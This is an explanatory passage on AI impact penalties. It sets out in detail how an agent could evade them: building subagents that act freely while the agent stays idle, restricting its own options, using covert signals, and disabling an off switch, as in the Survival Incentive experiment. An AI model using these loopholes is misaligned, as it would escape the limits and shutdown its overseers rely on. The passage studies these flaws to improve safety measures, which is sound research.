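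The argument holds only in a deterministic world, because chance can make the two states differ even when the agent does the same thing in both. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* says in a footnote that the penalty then partly measures how random the environment is. If the subagent breaks the vase at step 2 with probability p, and the two states come from separate draws, the idle agent's average penalty is 0.5 · p · (1 − p), which falls to zero as p approaches 1. Randomness therefore restores a little of the penalty, but perversely, the agent can lower it by building a subagent that breaks the vase more reliably.

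Krakovna did not think the stepwise baseline without rollouts was worth analysing for subagents, because it misses all delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after being put on a conveyor belt. That explanation fits the 10-step example, where the broken vase is a delayed effect of switching the subagent on. But a subagent's delayed effects are less limited than those of putting a vase on a belt, where the vase can only fall off the end, because a subagent can carry out a whole task while its maker stands idle.

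Her prediction that attainable utility would be safe under the inaction baseline did not hold up as well. Attainable utility is indexical, so the measure does not automatically include what the subagent can do. Armstrong found that the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses in the agent's abilities.

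## How the treatment of gains and losses changes the subagent result

Armstrong first thought that relative reachability with the inaction baseline was safe for the same reason as twenty billion questions, because the agent can't influence the baseline state. Four days later he corrected this, noting that the distance between the current state and the baseline state still depends on the agent, because "reachable" means reachable by that particular agent. A robot with arms can close an open door but a robot without arms can't, so the same two states can produce different penalties.

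Relative reachability is therefore *indexical*, like attainable utility, and in principle it can fail to count whatever a subagent can do. Subagents still don't undermine it under the inaction baseline, but only because it ignores gains in reachability.

### The agent's power and the pair's

Krakovna and colleagues call relative reachability and attainable utility *value-difference measures*. Both compare how well the agent could do on each item in a list from the actual state and from the baseline state, then add up the weighted differences. The items are target states in relative reachability and auxiliary rewards in attainable utility.

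For an item k, let b_k be how well the agent could have done from the baseline state. Armstrong treats b_k as a constant, because the agent has no control over what would have happened if it had done nothing. Let v_k(π, ρ) be how well k turns out from the actual state if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The agent has programmed the subagent in advance, so the subagent's policy is a fixed response to the agent's own, written σ(π). The agent's *excess power* over k is then

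P_k = max over π of v_k(π, σ(π)) − b_k

and the excess power of the agent and subagent together is

Q_k = max over π and ρ of v_k(π, ρ) − b_k

In the second formula the subagent drops its program and works for k as well. A designer would like to limit Q_k but can't write it into the penalty without first identifying the subagent. Armstrong proved that a penalty on losses limits the pair anyway:

1. Any combination of policies that the agent can bring about by itself, π with σ(π), is also open to the pair. The pair's maximum covers all of these and more, so Q_k is at least as large as P_k.
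2. The truncated difference charges max(−P_k, 0) for item k. This amount never rises as power rises, so the charge for the pair, max(−Q_k, 0), is no larger than the charge for the agent.
3. The penalty is a sum of these charges with weights that are never negative, so the pair's total is also no larger than the agent's.

If the designer keeps the agent's penalty below 0.1, the pair's penalty is also below 0.1, even if the designer doesn't know that a subagent exists.

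Suppose a subagent in the vase-and-door world has broken the vase, which is whole in the baseline state. If nobody can mend it, the penalty is 0.5 for both the agent and the pair. If the subagent could mend it but doesn't take orders, the agent can no longer reach the two states with a whole vase but the pair can, so the penalties are 0.5 and 0. If the subagent would mend it on request, both penalties are 0. The agent's penalty can overstate what the pair has lost but can't understate it.

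### When the penalty counts gains

A penalty on gains, max(P_k, 0), rises with power, so the second step of the proof now gives the opposite result, that the pair's penalty is at least as large as the agent's. Limiting the agent's penalty therefore no longer limits the pair's.

In the same world, suppose the wind has broken the vase in both the actual and the baseline state, and the agent builds a subagent that can mend vases but takes no orders. The agent still can't get a whole vase, so its penalty is 0 even with the absolute difference. If the penalty were calculated for the agent and subagent together, it would be 0.5, because the two of them could get a whole vase.

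A weaker limit remains because the agent's excess power is a maximum over all its policies, including the one it is actually following. P_k therefore can't be lower than what the two machines will achieve for k. If the subagent is going to mend the vase, the agent can have a whole vase just by waiting, and the absolute difference gives a penalty of 0.5. The subagent can have the ability to mend the vase without incurring this penalty, as long as it never uses it. Armstrong describes this as a change from limiting what the agents could do to limiting what they do.

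In the corridor with the teleporters, suppose the auxiliary reward for the red button is 1, γ is 0.99, and any robot on the button earns the reward. Only a teleporting robot can reach the button. The agent starts two moves from a glowing square and would need one more turn to teleport, so its value for the red button is γ³, or about 0.970. An idle agent would stay there, so this is also the baseline value. If the agent stepped onto the glowing square, its value would rise to 0.990 and it would incur a penalty of about 0.02 per step, which a large β can make prohibitive.

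If the subagent steps onto the square, the agent is still two moves away, with a value of 0.970 and no penalty. The subagent can now teleport to the blue button and complete the task. It still can't press the red button, because then the agent would only have to wait for the auxiliary reward, and its value would rise. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that attainable utility roughly turns into twenty billion questions. But a single red button that nobody presses is a much weaker check on power than billions of variables. Armstrong expects that a subagent could usually become very powerful without noticeably raising the auxiliary rewards, and could then take full control of them.

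### Independent and obedient subagents

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* treats gains and losses, the two halves of the absolute difference, separately in another gridworld. The direct route to the blue button takes nine turns and passes beside the red button, which is eight turns from the agent's starting square. A winding corridor takes 28 turns and never comes within eight squares of the red button. If the penalty counts only gains and β is high, an agent working alone takes the corridor. A subagent can take the direct route, since the agent itself is still eight turns from the red button, so building one is worthwhile if construction takes fewer than 19 turns.

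This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could shout "go south" as the subagent passed the red button, and the subagent obeyed, the agent would be one turn from the auxiliary reward and would incur the penalty.

If the penalty counts only losses, the agent needs an obedient subagent instead. In this version the red button is 15 turns away and the subagent has no legs, so the agent has to hand over its own. The agent can then no longer walk to the button, and the value of reaching it falls from γ¹⁵, about 0.86, to zero. The agent avoids this loss only if the subagent would still go to the button on request, in which case the pair has kept the ability that the penalty was meant to protect, as the proof requires.

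The absolute difference imposes both conditions. If the red button is eight turns away, the subagent must be ready to go there when ordered and must take exactly eight turns to arrive. Armstrong compares this to a person who spends all their cash but carries a bank card, so they can always get more.

Every further auxiliary reward adds another such condition. In Armstrong's general recipe, the subagent disables the agent until it can only do nothing or ask the subagent to raise one of the auxiliary rewards. If asked, the subagent would raise that reward to its baseline level and no further. The agent never asks, so the subagent can do the task, and the penalty is zero however powerful the subagent becomes. In the extreme version, the agent is a small box inside the subagent.

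This method needs a subagent that could match the baseline value of every auxiliary reward, and Armstrong has no proof that an agent can always build one without incurring a large penalty while building it. The guarantee for losses holds for every subagent, so it doesn't have this weakness.

### The summary table and Krakovna's prediction

*Subagents and impact measures*, the page of tables that closes Armstrong's original series, sorts the results by baseline and by how the penalty counts differences. The table below also shows what each penalty still limits once a subagent is running.

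| Measure | Baseline | Does a subagent neutralise the penalty? | What the penalty still limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | stepwise inaction, no rollouts | yes | nothing, in a deterministic world |
| Twenty billion questions | inaction | no | changes to the listed variables, whoever makes them |
| Relative reachability, truncated | inaction | no | the pair's losses of reachability |
| Attainable utility, absolute | inaction | mostly | the pair's losses of ability, and the gains it makes use of |

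Armstrong adds that the last two results technically depend on how the penalty counts differences, not on whether it measures reachability or attainable utility. Relative reachability with the absolute difference therefore belongs in the bottom row, and attainable utility with truncation belongs in the row above. Descriptions of the measures can obscure this. For instance, Lindner and colleagues write that attainable utility penalises any change that reduces the agent's ability, but the formula they give uses the absolute value, so it also penalises increases, which is where the loophole arises.

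Krakovna predicted that attainable utility would be safe under the inaction baseline. This is true of the truncated version but not of the absolute version, which Turner and colleagues use. She also correctly suspected that the stepwise baseline was not the only cause of the subagent problem. Measures based on the agent's options also contribute when they count gains.

Turner doubted that the measures differed so sharply. In a comment on the tables, he wrote that if relative reachability really avoided the problem, one could fix attainable utility by choosing auxiliary rewards for being in particular states. Changing the rewards would not be enough, because an absolute penalty on reachability has the same loophole. The reply to Turner was that the two measures formally have the same problem, but attainable utility tries to keep the agent's power low while relative reachability tries to keep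 it high, and a subagent undermines only the first aim.

Turner also pointed out that a real agent can't observe the whole state, so it would limit changes in its beliefs about what it can reach. This is a fair objection to applying the proof outside a gridworld. The proof's first step compares what the agent could do with what the pair could do, and an agent that overestimates its own reach will report a smaller loss than the pair's actual loss.

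### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof shows that a subagent can't hide a loss, but not that a subagent is harmless, because truncated relative reachability doesn't limit the growth of power. If the agent itself stepped onto the teleporter, it could reach every state at least as well as before, so its penalty would be zero. The penalty restricts a subagent on the teleporter no more than it restricts the agent.

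Extra power can even reduce the penalty. A subagent that would mend any vase on request keeps every state with a whole vase reachable, so without discounting, all the vases could stay broken with no penalty. The measure also counts only what the agent can reach. If an obedient subagent locks the vase in a cupboard and keeps the key, the people in the house can't get at it, but the agent's reachability hasn't fallen.

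An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues shows the same gap without a subagent. In the Survival Incentive environment, taken from Turner and colleagues, the agent is switched off before it reaches its goal unless it first disables the off switch. With the inaction baseline, under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty used truncation and left it alone when the penalty used the absolute difference. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

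The inaction baseline result supports the reason Turner and colleagues gave for counting gains. In the comparison world the shutdown goes ahead, so staying on is a gain. Truncation ignores this gain, so the task reward decides what the agent does, however high β is. The absolute difference penalises it, so a large enough β makes the penalty outweigh the reward for reaching the goal.

The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern doesn't hold in a similar environment by Leike and colleagues, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Still, the experiment leaves a designer who uses the inaction baseline with a choice between truncation, which limits the damage a subagent can do but gives the agent no reason to accept shutdown, and the absolute difference, which gives the agent a reason but leaves the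 subagent's power mostly unchecked.

Penalising the absolute difference might not keep the off switch effective either if the agent could build a subagent. The agent could let people switch it off, exactly as in the comparison world, so its own excess power would be zero while the subagent continued the task. The Survival Incentive environment can't test this, because it has no parts for building a second robot and the episode ends when the agent is shut down.

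More recent work on *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown, deals with this case directly. A usual requirement is that any agent built by a corrigible agent is corrigible too. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for rewriting a goal so that subagents and successors inherit corrigibility, with no loss of performance as long as nobody requests an update.

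Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps an impact penalty but doesn't rely on it alone to protect the off switch. The agent has five rewards, weighted so that an earlier one always outweighs the later ones: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact reward uses absolute differences in expected features of the state, such as whether the switch works. None of these features is a maximum over what the agent could do, so the measure isn't indexical and the excess-power loophole doesn't arise in the same form. Nayebi also proves a bound on the probability of safety violations for agents that create other agents. However, the penalty can only protect features that someone has listed, and the same is true of the twenty billion questions approach.

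### Giving up one's own options

An agent can use this loophole without a subagent. Its excess power depends on what it could do next, so it can reduce a penalty on gains by making itself less able to act. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* presents the subagent as a special case of this, which lets the agent choose its restrictions very precisely.

In July 2020 Armstrong gave an example in which a robot can reach a blue button in 8 moves or by a detour of 46. The auxiliary reward is again for a red button, which is 7 moves from the start and 3 from the closest point on the short route. With γ at 0.99, the robot's value for the red button rises from 0.932 to 0.970 along the short route, so under the inaction baseline it is penalised by up to 0.038 per step. The detour avoids the penalty but reduces the discounted task reward from 0.92 to 0.63.

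Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, until it has gone past. The red button then never comes within seven moves, and the robot can take the short route without a penalty. Armstrong calls such an agent *time-inconsistent*, because it would give up some reward for the chance to restrict its own later choices. This is strange, since the robot never had any interest in going south.

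A commenter thought that letting an agent offset gains in power by giving up other abilities might sometimes be welcome, since the agent could then gain only the narrow power its task needs. This is true of a robot that gives up the ability to move in a direction it doesn't need, but less true of an agent that gives up the ability to command its own subagent, because that lowers the penalty while making the arrangement more dangerous.

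Shah replied that a penalty like attainable utility is normally just a reward that depends on the state, and that agents with such rewards are time-consistent. He considered the example an exception because the robot's restriction on itself is outside the environment but still changes the penalty. A designer could include the restriction in the environment by adding a state variable that records whether the robot has restricted itself, but the reward would then depend on that variable, which intuitively it should not.

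*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) attributes the inconsistency to the maximum over the agent's own policies, which makes the penalty depend on the set of actions available. Without that dependence, the agent has no reason to restrict itself. The stepwise baseline, which restarts at every step, is not the cause, because a penalty that compares the present state with the previous one can still be an ordinary reward function. Armstrong also agrees with Shah that moving the restriction into the state solves the problem formally but doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The robot's set of actions stays the same, but it enters a state in which "go south" has the same effect as doing nothing.

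A reader suggested that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as if the robot had never restricted itself, so the robot would gain nothing. This would work for the robot that can't turn south. For an agent with a subagent, the evaluator would first have to identify the subagent, then work out which orders it could have been built to obey.

Whether truncated relative reachability is immune to the subagent problem depends on how the designer calculates the baseline value b_k. It ought to be immune, because it penalises losses and an agent that gives up options loses access to states. Suppose a subagent has broken the vase in the vase-and-door world, and the agent then permanently gives up every action except the noop. Suppose also that reachability is undiscounted, the baseline is the inaction baseline, and the vase is whole in the comparison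 world.

| Where the restriction enters the calculation | Penalty if the agent keeps its actions | Penalty if it gives them up |
|---|---|---|
| recorded in the state, so only the actual agent is restricted | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| applied to the action set used for both states | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first row has eight states, because each of the original four comes with and without the restriction. The idle agent in the comparison world could still reach all eight, while the restricted agent can reach only its current state. It has lost access to seven of the eight, and giving up these options increases the penalty, as it should.

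The second row has four states, and the designer asks what the agent could reach from each of the two states with its current actions. A paralysed agent could reach only one state from either of them, so it has lost only that one. In a world with ten doors, the penalty would fall from 0.5 to about 0.0005. An agent that needs its arms for the task would not paralyse itself, but an agent whose subagent is doing the task no longer needs them.

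Armstrong's proof assumes that the agent can't control b_k, and the second calculation violates that assumption. The agent in the comparison world never gave anything up, so its reachability should be calculated with the full set of actions. The original experiments avoided this mistake by accident, because Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability from a record of transitions, and nothing the agent did later could remove a transition from that record. A paralysed agent would still have a penalty of 0.5. A designer who replaced the record with a model of the agent's current abilities would have to keep a separate, unrestricted model for the baseline.

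## The dispute over whether inaction rollouts penalise subagents

Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, an agent can build a subagent, then do nothing, and receive no penalty for whatever the subagent breaks. In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna objected that the baseline was meant to be used with inaction rollouts. With rollouts, the penalty for building a subagent is based on the difference between two predicted futures in which the agent takes no further action, one with the subagent and one without it.

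### The ten-step case with rollouts

Krakovna gave no figures, but the ten-step episode in the vase-and-door world supplies some. The agent builds the subagent at step 1, and the subagent breaks the vase at step 2. In the future without a subagent the vase stays whole, so all four target states have a rollout value of 1. In the future with one, the vase is whole just after step 1 and broken from then on. The two states with a whole vase therefore count as reachable only at k = 0, which has a weight of 1 − γ, or 0.01 with γ at 0.99. Each of them loses 0.99, the other two lose nothing, and the average over all four is

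2 × 0.99 / 4 = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

The agent pays this once, at step 1. Afterwards it does nothing, both futures contain the subagent, and the penalty is zero.

An agent that breaks the vase itself incurs a penalty of 0.5. With rollouts, delegating to a subagent reduces that penalty by only 0.005, whereas without them it removes the penalty entirely. With β at 10, the reduction is worth 0.05 points, and the agent will usually lose more than that in the time it takes to build the subagent. Rollouts also restore the effect of a high β. With β at 200, the agent loses 99 points instead of 100 when a subagent breaks the eggs, which is still far more than the 50 points it earns for the omelette. If the subagent waits until step 10 to break the vase, the penalty falls slightly further, to 0.5 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.457.

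This assumes that the agent predicts the future with a model that includes the subagent, even though the four listed states leave it out. Krakovna and colleagues compute rollouts by predicting the effect of a noop from the listed state alone. "Vase intact, door closed" describes the room both before and after the agent builds the subagent, so an agent whose model contains only the four states would predict an intact vase in both futures and receive no penalty. Listing the subagent in the state may not be enough. An agent that assumes an untried noop changes nothing, as in the 2020 experiments on future tasks, would predict that its first subagent will do nothing.

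### What the rollouts miss in Armstrong's example

Krakovna granted that rollouts don't penalise building the subagent in the teleporter corridor of *Appendix*, because the auxiliary reward there counts only the agent's own presses of the red button, and because the subagent never goes to the button. If the reward counted a press by any robot, and the subagent did press the button, the rollout would include the press and the agent would be penalised for building the subagent.

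So the agent can avoid a penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards. Krakovna thought this limited the problem, since the designer can choose rewards that any subagent will achieve. Her example was a reward for reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. If nothing in the world changes without the agent, the future without a subagent stays in that state forever, while the future with one leaves it at least once.

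However, the resulting penalty is very small. Attainable utility compares what the agent *could* achieve, and an agent in an untouched room can leave the starting state at any time by opening the door. If the reward works like reachability with γ at 0.99, its attainable value is 0.99 in the starting state and 1 in any other. Building a subagent therefore adds at most 0.01. Opening the door and leaving it open also adds 0.01, so the penalty registers the subagent but doesn't distinguish it from any other lasting change.

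### An inaction baseline that starts late

Armstrong replied that rollouts effectively turn the stepwise baseline into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the subagent. The agent has slightly more control than under the ordinary inaction baseline, because it can choose when that happens.

A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* doubted this, because a stepwise comparison always branches off at the last step and so matches the inaction baseline only at first. Armstrong answered that the two match in this case because the agent does nothing after building the subagent. He seems to be right, since every later comparison comes to zero, leaving only the one between a future with the subagent and a future in which the agent had stayed idle.

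The earlier results for the inaction baseline then apply. Attainable utility with the absolute difference still does little to limit the subagent's power, but a subagent can't stop truncated relative reachability from counting a loss. So for the second measure, Armstrong comes close to conceding Krakovna's point. The size of the penalty still differs, since the agent receives a single penalty of 0.495 in the ten-step case, compared with a total of 4.5 under the ordinary inaction baseline.

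In the next comment, Armstrong argued that the penalty for building a subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing something else useful. An intelligent subagent can adjust the auxiliary rewards much more precisely than ordinary actions can, so building one might incur a smaller penalty than almost anything else the agent could do. *In theory* goes further and suggests that the penalty requires the agent to build a subagent if nothing else has such fine control.

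Fine control helps little in the ten-step case. If nobody can mend the vase, the subagent can't make states with an intact vase reachable again, and the agent receives nearly the same penalty whoever breaks it. The argument is stronger when the agent's ordinary work incurs a series of penalties that a subagent would avoid.

### Delegating to escape repeated penalties

Krakovna accepted that an agent can benefit from building a subagent. On a winding road, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise a driver at every bend for not crashing, while the inaction baseline doesn't. An agent that builds a subagent swaps the stepwise baseline for the inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, which may reduce its total penalty. Krakovna called this a general problem with rollouts that needs fixing.

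The red-light example shows how much the exchange is worth, though neither she nor Armstrong calculated it. Suppose again that hitting the pedestrian is a deviation of 0.5 and that the collision comes one noop after the car accelerates. The agent can drive the car itself, or it can build a driver while the car is still parked and then do nothing. Suppose also that building the driver incurs no penalty and that γ is 0.99.

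| Who drives | Total penalty, truncated | Total penalty, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| the agent, running the light | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| the agent, stopping at the light | 0.495 | 0.995 |
| a subagent that runs the light | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| a subagent that stops at the light | 0 | 0 |

An agent that drives is penalised for the predicted collision whether or not it later brakes. If it instead builds a careful driver, the rollout includes the driver's braking, so the pedestrian survives whether the agent builds the driver or does nothing. With β at 200, an agent working alone stays parked, but it can build a careful driver and collect the 50 points for arriving, minus whatever it loses by spending time on construction.

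If the agent builds a subagent to run an errand, the whole errand follows from a single action, so the penalty depends on how the errand ends. The agent therefore has a reason to build a subagent that drives better than the agent would. Better driving is welcome, but the truncated penalty doesn't limit how powerful the subagent may be.

The inaction baseline removes this particular reason to delegate, because an agent that stops at the light pays nothing there anyway.

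### Behaving well only in the imagined case

Armstrong made another argument in a separate post, *(In)action rollouts*. The penalty values a predicted state by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing for some number of turns and then pursued one particular target, such as a state with a whole vase or the red button. The agent will never actually pursue any of these targets. It can therefore program the subagent to cooperate if the agent ever does, and to act freely otherwise. Each target then remains exactly as attainable as it was in the baseline.

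This requires the subagent to know which case it is in. Armstrong assumes that the agent reveals its policy, perhaps by attaching to its actions a message that has no effect on the outside world. If the imagined agent begins with a noop, the real one uses a slightly different noop so that the subagent can tell them apart.

Armstrong himself found something "slightly dubious" here. The subagent might know from the start which target the imagined agent will pursue, or it might learn this only when the pursuit begins, in which case it has to stay ready for every target. He avoided the question by switching to a stricter penalty, which compares the two futures at every step. The original formula adds up each future before comparing them, so a gain at one time can cancel a loss at another. Under the stricter penalty, the subagent behaves as it would under an inaction baseline until it sees that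 the agent has departed from the imagined policy. After that, it is almost unrestricted, though the actual present state still limits it slightly.

Krakovna wrote that she didn't understand the proposal. She had thought that the agent would build the subagent and then do nothing forever, so she asked in what sense it would follow a policy of pursuing a target. She also asked how anyone would choose the target and the number of idle turns before the pursuit. She couldn't see how a subagent could keep every target at its baseline value, for every number of idle turns, unless the subagent also did nothing. She added that the post hadn't addressed her earlier point that building a subagent incurs a penalty if the subagent actually achieves an auxiliary reward. She suggested going through the original gridworld.

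Armstrong agreed that he should redo the argument with examples, and promised to write a further clarification. He explained that the agent really does nothing forever. It pursues a target only in the calculation, which covers every target and every number of idle turns. The subagent has only one target to look after if it can recognise the imagined case at once, but needs to keep control over many if it has to wait. He thought that in practice the agent could signal that the case was real by taking some action with a tiny impact, and hence a tiny penalty. The thread does not settle Krakovna's questions, including how a busy subagent could preserve every target.

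### A signal and a spare vase

Neither of them tried the trick in a world small enough to calculate, but the vase-and-door world is small enough. The calculation here uses undiscounted reachability, a γ of 0.99 in the rollouts, and the truncated difference.

Suppose first that the subagent stands still while the agent takes ordinary noops, and starts work when the agent blinks a light. The agent gets no penalty for building the subagent at step 1, because the rollout contains only ordinary noops, so the subagent never moves. At step 2 the agent blinks the light. The subagent will now break the vase one step later, which it wouldn't have done without the blink, so the agent gets a penalty of 0.495. The blink is a small action, but it is penalised because a correct model predicts how the subagent will respond to it.

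In a deterministic world with a correct model, no arrangement of signals lets the agent avoid the penalty. Before the agent builds anything, the predicted future contains an intact vase, and in the end the vase is broken, so the prediction has to change at some step. Because the prediction already assumes noops, it can change only when the agent does something else, and the agent is penalised at that step. Dividing the plan between building and signalling only moves the penalty from one action to the other, although a longer delay before the damage still reduces it.

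Armstrong's fuller post, which appeared six days after *(In)action rollouts*, at first had the same flaw. A commenter called Gurkenglas pointed out that a robot which signals by spinning would be penalised for the spin, because the subagent runs free if the robot has spun but not if it has only waited. Armstrong then corrected the post. The corrected version says that if the rollouts consist of noops and the agent also takes noops, the subagent can't tell the two cases apart and never becomes completely free.

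The trick still works if the designer uses one policy for the baseline action and another for the rollouts. Suppose the baseline action is a noop but the rollouts have the agent walking back to its charger. The subagent restrains itself only while the agent walks towards the charger. The agent stands still instead, which frees the subagent, and standing still never incurs a penalty because it is the baseline action. Armstrong took this as a reason to use the same policy for both. A designer who replaces the noop with something safer, such as following the road, would allow the trick by changing only the rollouts.

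Now suppose the subagent needs no signal. It breaks the vase on its way to the reward. It carries a spare and would put it on the shelf if the agent asked, but the agent never does. As with the subagent that mends vases on request, all four target states remain reachable throughout the rollout, so the penalty is zero even though the vase is broken.

This is a working version of Armstrong's idea. The subagent doesn't have to know in advance whether it is in the imagined case or the real one, because it can tell from the request. This also answers one of Krakovna's doubts, at least in this small world, since the subagent keeps every target at its baseline value for any number of idle turns while doing plenty of other things. But it can do this only for damage it can undo, so without a spare vase the agent's penalty is again 0.495.

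The ordinary inaction baseline also gives zero penalty in the spare vase case, so the rollouts aren't really the cause. An agent with its own spare in a cupboard could even break the vase itself without penalty, because undiscounted reachability counts what the agent could restore, whether or not it ever will. Discounting reachability at 0.99 would add only about 0.005 to the penalty for the step it takes to ask. A state description that distinguishes the original vase from the spare would add more, because the original can't be recovered, but someone would have to decide which objects are worth distinguishing.

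### Naming the subagent

A designer might try to prevent these tricks by explicitly including subagents in the penalty. In the gridworld of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the subagent passes beside the red button while its maker is eight turns away. With γ at 0.99, the maker's value for the red button is 0.923. If the penalty were based on what the subagent could do, the value would be 0.99, and the penalty would reflect the increase.

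To calculate that figure, the designer has to suppose that the subagent turned south. It is hard to know what it would mean to suppose that Armstrong's boulder, rolling along the same path, decided to go south. Saying that the agent might have programmed the robot differently doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the agent might also have pushed the boulder differently. A rule that counts everything the agent could have set in motion differently would cover nearly every action it takes. Armstrong called identifying subagents in general "a very tricky unsolved problem" and suspected that it has no solution.

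A definition of a subagent would also have to exclude humans. One reader of the post thought that the loophole existed because the penalty doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. The reader gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl walks around and breaks a vase. Who is responsible depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and people have developed complicated rules to settle such questions. Another commenter disagreed and called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact.

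Krakovna didn't think the penalty needed a definition of a subagent. With her auxiliary reward, the designer only has to recognise the starting state, before the subagent existed, and never has to tell the other states apart. She is right that damage can be penalised without a definition. The 0.495 came from a broken vase, and the calculation would be the same whether a robot or a boulder broke it.

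Her answer is less convincing as a way to limit a subagent's power. The reward for leaving the starting state adds at most 0.01, as it does for opening a door. If the room has a ticking clock, the future without a subagent also leaves the starting state, and even that small difference can disappear. If the states don't include subagents, as in *In theory*, the state just after the agent builds one can be identical to the state in which it did nothing, so the subagent can't affect the reward until it acts.

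*Corrigibility Transformation*, a more recent theoretical paper, aims for agents to create only other agents that accept correction, but its definitions also assume a known set of actions that create agents of the wrong kind. A designer who had such a list could penalise those actions directly, without a baseline or a rollout.
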